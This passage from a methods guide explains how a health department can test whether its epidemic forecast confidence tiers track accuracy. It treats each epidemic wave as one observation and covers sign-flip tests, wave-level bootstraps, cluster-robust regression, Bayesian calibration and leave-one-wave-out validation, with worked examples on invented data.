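Results from different states in one national influenza season seem strongly dependent, since an early start or a new strain can affect every state. Results from countries in different hemispheres, or from epidemics in different years, should depend on each other less. Results for three diseases in one winter are somewhere in between, because the viruses differ but the hospitals and holiday gatherings are the same. If results for the three diseases had a correlation of 0.2 within each winter and none between winters, 15 results from five winters would be worth about 11 independent ones.

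Akgun and colleagues also point out that the dependence that matters is in the comparison being made, not in the errors themselves. This helps when testing confidence tiers within a wave. Suppose high-confidence forecasts are right 80% of the time and low-confidence ones 60% in an ordinary wave, but 60% and 40% in a wave that starts early. The early start affects every state, but the gap is 20 percentage points in both waves. In that case, forecasts from many states can measure the gap quite precisely even in one season.

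Many forecasts from one wave can't establish the usual gap in accuracy between high- and low-confidence forecasts if a shock shared by all states changes that gap. For example, a new variant might mislead forecasters most where they had the most data and so felt surest, leaving high-confidence forecasts right 40% of the time and low-confidence ones 50%. Every state would then show the same reversal, and even a thousand forecasts would give a precise estimate of the gap only for that wave. Estimating how much the gap varies between waves requires data from more waves.

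Epidemic forecasters have no standard way to allow for all this. The usual test for a difference between two forecasters' scores, the Diebold-Mariano test, can allow for links between successive weeks, but Bracher and colleagues note that it has no widely accepted extension for forecasts that cover several places or horizons at once. The European evaluation of 32 countries used no formal test because its researchers thought it unclear how best to compare so many models. Akgun and colleagues' tests handle many places, but the theory behind them also assumes many time periods.

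## How to test whether confidence tracks accuracy

A health department can run a sound test of its confidence labels, but it has to set the rules before the season, keep every forecast as issued, and treat each wave as a single observation. It can use methods from economics and climate science, where researchers also work with thousands of related forecasts from a few independent periods.

### Fix the rules first

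Before the first forecast, the department should write down the claims it will make, the confidence tiers it will use and the rule for judging each claim. For example, it might claim that a county's influenza admissions will be at least 20% higher in two weeks than they are now, and judge that claim on the figures in the state's reporting system eight weeks after the target week. Without a fixed date for judging, a later revision could change the result, as it did for CDC's RSV statement for 2025–26.

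The department should also choose one main comparison and state what result would count as success. *LatENSO v1.0* (2026), a study of El Niño forecasts, specified four comparisons and their acceptance criteria in advance. Without a main comparison, four horizons and three phases give 12 chances to find a difference. Even if the tiers were unrelated to accuracy, 12 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) addresses this problem with wider confidence bands that cover all the comparisons at once.

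Analysts also must not use the outcomes to choose the groups. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) explains that results are invalid when analysts choose groups from the data and then test them as if they had been fixed. Analysts therefore have to keep the tier cutoffs and phase definitions they set at the start.

*Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a Google model's numerical descriptions of places, drawn from web searches, mobility and weather, improve disease forecasts. It followed this principle for cholera in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where it classified health zones using only data from before the test period, but not for dengue in Mexico, where it grouped forecasts by the number of cases that later occurred. Three months ahead, the Google data improved dengue forecasts for places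 that had cases but made them slightly too high for places that had none. Raising every forecast could produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that the data help to predict outbreaks.

### Keep forecasts and data as they stood

The archive needs each forecast's issue date, target, horizon, probabilities or quantiles, and confidence tier. It also needs the surveillance data that forecasters had on the issue date. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a simple way to store this data. Every observation has the date of the events and the date of the report, so a revised figure is stored alongside the original.

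An analyst should classify the epidemic phase of each forecast using the data available when it was made, and take the outcome from the final data. Suppose a state reports 420 admissions one week and 400 the next, then revises the 400 to 460 two weeks later. A forecaster working from the original figures had reason to think the peak had passed, but an analyst using only the final data would classify that forecast as made during growth. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* notes that epidemic forecasters often overlook the need for real-time data. Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, warn that relying on provisional figures can seriously reduce accuracy.

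A department can use an existing system for its archive. The hubverse tools that Kerr and colleagues describe check each submission against a list of defined tasks and can also store the observed values. Zoltar has held about ten million rows of COVID-19 forecasts from more than 20 teams (Reich, Cornell and colleagues, 2020, *The Zoltar forecast archive*). With either system, the department would have to make sure that each record includes the confidence tier.

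The archive should also record changes in method. Frutos and colleagues could not use one influenza season's results to weight FluSight's models in the next, because the set of models differed from year to year. A tier's past results may be just as hard to apply to new forecasts if the department changes how it assigns the tier.

### One difference for each wave

Category forecasts are either right or wrong, so their accuracy is the share that are right. For interval forecasts, the department can divide the average weighted interval score (WIS) by the average WIS of a baseline forecast for the same targets. FluSight's baseline repeats the previous week's admissions, with a spread based on past week-to-week changes.

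Suppose high-tier forecasts have an average weighted interval score (WIS) of 20 and low-tier forecasts 60, while the baseline scores 40 on the high-tier targets and 80 on the low-tier ones. The raw scores differ by a factor of three, but much of that gap is because the high-tier targets were easier. Dividing by the baseline's scores gives relative scores of 0.50 and 0.75, so the high tier's is a third lower, which is better. If the department assigns tiers by interval width, it should compare the errors of the forecast medians instead of WIS, because WIS includes width.

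The comparison must also use forecasts with the same horizon and epidemic phase, since both affect accuracy regardless of confidence tier. For example, *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* found that two models' overprediction in five cities occurred mostly before the peak.

For each combination of horizon and phase within a wave, the analyst subtracts low-tier accuracy from high-tier accuracy, then takes a weighted average of the differences. A sensible weight is the number of high-tier forecasts times the number of low-tier ones, divided by their sum. For example, a wave might have a difference of 10 points one week ahead, based on 90 high-tier and 10 low-tier forecasts, and a difference of 20 points three weeks ahead, based on 50 of each. The weights are then 9 and 25, and the average for the wave is (9 × 10 + 25 × 20)/34,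 or about 17.4 points.

### A test on six waves

In this invented record, each wave has 500 forecasts in each tier, all with the same horizon and phase:

| Wave | High tier right | Low tier right | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 4 | 50% | 55% | −5 |
| 5 | 85% | 60% | 25 |
| 6 | 80% | 65% | 15 |
| Mean | 75% | 59.2% | 15.8 |

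The differences add up to 95. For the sign-flip test, the analyst tries all 64 combinations of plus and minus signs. Only two combinations total 95 or more, the actual one and the one that turns −5 into +5 (total 105), so the one-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03.

*On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives a step-by-step version of this test for records with few clusters (here, waves). That version is two-sided, so it also counts the two combinations with totals of −95 and −105, which raises the p-value to 4/64, or 0.06. A one-sided test is reasonable here because the claim has a direction, but the department must choose it before seeing the results.

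The same test can produce an interval for the true gap. The analyst subtracts a possible gap from all six differences, reruns the two-sided test, and keeps every gap that the test does not reject. With six equally weighted waves, the 95% interval always runs from the smallest difference to the largest, here from −5 to 30 points.

Another option is a bootstrap over whole waves. The analyst draws at random from the six waves six times, allowing repeats, and keeps all the forecasts from each drawn wave together. The analyst then calculates the mean difference, repeats the whole procedure 10,000 times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the means. *LatENSO v1.0* uses this method with 36 years of forecasts, because resampling overlapping forecasts one by one would understate the uncertainty.

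The simplest method is a t-test on the six differences. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe the general form, which estimates the effect once in each cluster and uses a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. The methods give very different intervals:

| Method | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Treating all 6,000 forecasts as independent | 13.5 to 18.2 |
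| Bootstrap over waves | 7 to 24 |
| t-test on six differences | 3 to 29 |
| Sign-flip test | −5 to 30 |

The bootstrap interval is too narrow because six waves are too few to show how much waves can vary. Fewer than one in 1,000 draws has a mean of zero or less, which greatly overstates the evidence. Pohle and colleagues report that a similar bootstrap, which resamples blocks of time, also tends to underestimate uncertainty, especially in small samples. The t-test relies on the differences being roughly normal, and six waves are too few to check that. It therefore seems sensible to base the conclusion on the sign-flip test and use the bootstrap as a second check. When Muslim and colleagues compared estimates of deaths from heart disease, they accepted a difference only if a sign-flip test and a bootstrap both supported it.

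Their clusters were 48 states in a single year, but an epidemic forecaster who clustered by state would miss any shock that affected all the states. *SpatialEpiBench* (2026), which compares epidemic forecasting methods, bootstraps across months, but months can also be too short because several can belong to the same wave. If two waves may be related, such as a summer and a winter wave of the same variant, the analyst should repeat the test with the two combined. *LatENSO v1.0* has a similar check, with blocks of two, three and four years.

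The sign-flip test can mislead when the high-confidence tier does badly in rare waves, because it assumes that a gap of −20 is as likely as a gap of +20 if confidence is uninformative. Suppose the high tier is usually better by 5 points but is worse by 40 points in one wave out of nine. The average gap is then zero. But there is a 49% chance that six waves in a row will all show a gap of +5, and the test will then give a p-value of 1/64. No calculation on those six waves could reveal the occasional 40-point loss. The department should therefore avoid promising that high-confidence forecasts will still be more accurate in an unusual wave if its record contains no such wave.

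### Three tiers

If there are three confidence tiers, the analyst can number low, moderate and high as 0, 1 and 2 and fit a straight line to their accuracy in each wave. The slope is the average gain in accuracy per tier. Suppose that in one wave 50 of 100 low-tier forecasts are right, 39 of 60 moderate ones and 28 of 40 high ones. Accuracy is then 50%, 65% and 70%, and a line fitted with each tier weighted by its number of forecasts has a slope of 10.7 percentage points per tier. The sign-flip test then uses the six slopes instead of the six differences.

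This is a trend test that uses the wave as its unit of analysis. The standard Cochran-Armitage test treats every forecast as independent, so its p-values would be far too small for epidemic forecasts. The slope can also be positive when accuracy falls between two tiers. For example, if accuracy is 50%, 80% and 70% in the low-, moderate- and high-confidence tiers, the slope is positive even though moderate-confidence forecasts are the most accurate. The department should therefore publish the accuracy of every tier.

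### Regression with wave effects

A regression can take account of wave, horizon and phase together:

right = wave effect + horizon-and-phase effect + b × tier.

Here "right" is 1 or 0, and "tier" is 1 for high and 0 for low, so b is the gap in accuracy between tiers.

The wave effect prevents differences in difficulty between waves from creating a false gap in accuracy between the confidence tiers. Suppose both tiers are right 90% of the time in an easy wave and 50% of the time in a hard one. If the forecaster makes 80 high-tier and 20 low-tier forecasts in the easy wave, then 20 high-tier and 80 low-tier forecasts in the hard wave, the pooled accuracy is 82% for the high tier and 58% for the low tier. With wave effects included, b is zero, as it should be, because the two tiers are equally accurate within each wave.

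The usual standard error of b treats forecasts as independent. Cluster-robust standard errors allow forecasts within a wave to be correlated in any way, but they can be unreliable when there are few waves. MacKinnon and colleagues write that no number of clusters is always enough. Inference can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favorable cases and unreliable with 200 in others.

Tests on clustered data are especially unreliable in two situations. The first is when one cluster is much larger than the rest. In simulations that MacKinnon and colleagues describe, half the data came from one of 201 clusters, and a test that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them nearly 50% of the time. A pandemic wave with far more forecasts than any influenza season could have the same effect. The second is when a category occurs in only one cluster, which can make the standard error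 too small by a factor of five or more. This could happen if a department had used its high tier in only one wave.

With six waves, a linear regression is easier to defend than a logistic one, although logistic regression is more common for outcomes that are right or wrong. MacKinnon and colleagues say that very little is known about how cluster-robust tests perform for logistic models in small samples.

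Cai and colleagues offer a method that doesn't need the standard errors. The analyst runs the regression separately in each wave and applies the sign-flip test to the six estimates of b. This works only if every wave has both high-tier and low-tier forecasts for the same horizon and phase. If a wave lacks them, the analyst can merge it with another, but must choose which waves to merge without looking at the results. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) adds that the clusters must be independent and that none can be negligible in size. Merging raises the lowest possible one-sided p-value, which is 1/8 if six waves become three pairs.

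### Calibration comes second

The department should test whether the higher-confidence tiers are more accurate before it tests calibration. If the high tier is no more accurate than the low one, there is little reason to give them different probabilities.

Suppose the department had published an expected accuracy of 85% for its high tier. The tier's actual accuracy in the six waves differed from this by 0, −15, −5, −35, 0 and −5 points, an average of −10. The two-sided sign-flip test gives a p-value of 8/64, or 0.13, and the t-test gives an interval of 61% to 89% for the tier's true accuracy. The record supports the order of the tiers but can't show whether 85% is too high.

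A new tier may have only a handful of forecasts. If nine of the first ten prove right, calling the tier "90%" is probably too optimistic, because a good start is partly luck. Bayesian statistics offers a simple correction. The department starts with a prior, a statement of what it expected before seeing the tier's results. If about 70% of its forecasts are usually right, it might use a Beta(7,3) distribution, which acts like an earlier record of seven right and three wrong. Adding the new results gives

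(7 + 9)/(10 + 10) = 80%.

The 95% interval is still wide, from 60% to 94%. The prior matters less as the record grows, and 90 right out of 100 would give an estimate of 88%.

This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent. If all ten came from one wave and had a correlation of 0.3, they would carry as much information as 2.7 independent forecasts, and the estimate would be about 74%. With the same correlation, 900 correct forecasts out of 1,000 in one wave would raise the estimate only to 75%. For the six-wave record, the same approximation gives an estimate of 73% for the high tier. That is a better figure to publish than 85%, although the test could not rule out 85%.

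Different amounts of data can also reverse the order of the tiers. With the same prior, a high tier with two right out of two gets an estimate of 75%, while a moderate tier with 36 right out of 45 gets 78%. This does not mean the high tier is less accurate, so the department could publish one figure for both until the high tier has a longer record.

### Hold out whole waves

When the department calculates a figure from past forecasts, it needs to test that figure on different forecasts. Suppose 90 of 100 high-tier forecasts prove right in one wave and 50 of 100 in another. If the analyst splits the 200 forecasts at random, about 70% will be right in each half, so a figure of 70% will seem well calibrated. If the analyst instead uses the rate from one wave to predict the other, the prediction will be off by 40 points, whichever wave is used. The second test is a better guide to how the figure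 will perform in the next wave, because that wave will also be new.

Frutos and colleagues tested a FluSight ensemble that weighted models by their performance over the previous six weeks. Its national WIS was 3% better than the standard ensemble's in 2022–23 and 9% better in 2023–24. Anyone who adopted it on that record would have had a WIS 8% worse than the standard ensemble's in 2024–25. Another version, which used a two-week window and averages instead of medians, had more than twice the standard ensemble's WIS in 2022–23 but the best WIS of all in 2024–25.

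When there are few waves, researchers usually leave out one at a time and predict it from all the others. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* does this for influenza seasons, treating later seasons as past ones. It tests only seasons from 2010–11 onward, because regional records of data revisions did not begin until late 2009. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* covers 15 seasons but uses the final data, so its errors do not reflect the effect of provisional figures. A stricter test uses only earlier waves, as a real forecaster would have to, but leaves fewer waves to test.

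The analyst can also hold out waves to test whether the tier improves predictions based on horizon and phase. The analyst makes two predictions of the chance that each forecast is right, one from horizon and phase alone and one that adds the tier, then compares their Brier scores in the held-out wave. If the forecast includes a probability, both predictions should use it.

In the six-wave example, horizon and phase are the same throughout, so the prediction without the tier is the average accuracy in the other five waves. Using each tier's own average instead improves the Brier score from 0.223 to 0.218. A small gain is expected from a 15.8-point gap, since even a 20-point gap around an average of 60% improves the score only from 0.24 to 0.23. Using the tier improved the score in five waves but worsened it by 0.015 in wave 4, about the size of the improvement in wave 1. Each prediction uses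 most of the same waves, so the six gains are not fully independent and a sign-flip test on them would be only approximate.

### What to report

Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) set out general guidelines for reporting epidemic forecasts in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. A test of confidence tiers needs some further details, which a department could report like this:

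| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | County influenza admissions will be at least 20% higher in two weeks |
| Judging rule | State data eight weeks after the target week |
| Tiers | Low and high, with high published as 85% |
| Record | Six waves, 500 forecasts per tier in each, no change of method |
| Data for assigning phase | As available on the issue date |
| Main comparison | High minus low, same horizon and phase, one-sided sign-flip test |
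| Date of these decisions | Before the first forecast |

The results table should state what each result allows the department to say:

| Result | Value | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in each wave | 30, 10, 20, −5, 25, 15 points | The high tier was more accurate in five waves out of six |
| Mean difference | 15.8 points, p = 0.03 | High confidence has indicated greater accuracy for the same horizon and phase |
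| 95% interval for the gap | −5 to 30 points | The size of the gap is uncertain, and the department should not promise a minimum |
| High tier's accuracy | 75%, interval 61% to 89% | The record can't show whether 85% is calibrated |
| Estimate for the next wave | 73% | The department can publish this as a provisional figure |
| Brier score in waves left out | 0.223 without the tier, 0.218 with it | The tier added a little information on average, but misled in one wave |

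If the main comparison had given a p-value of 0.30, the department could conclude only that the record was inconclusive. To show that the tiers are uninformative, it would need a confidence interval that excludes any gap large enough to affect a decision.
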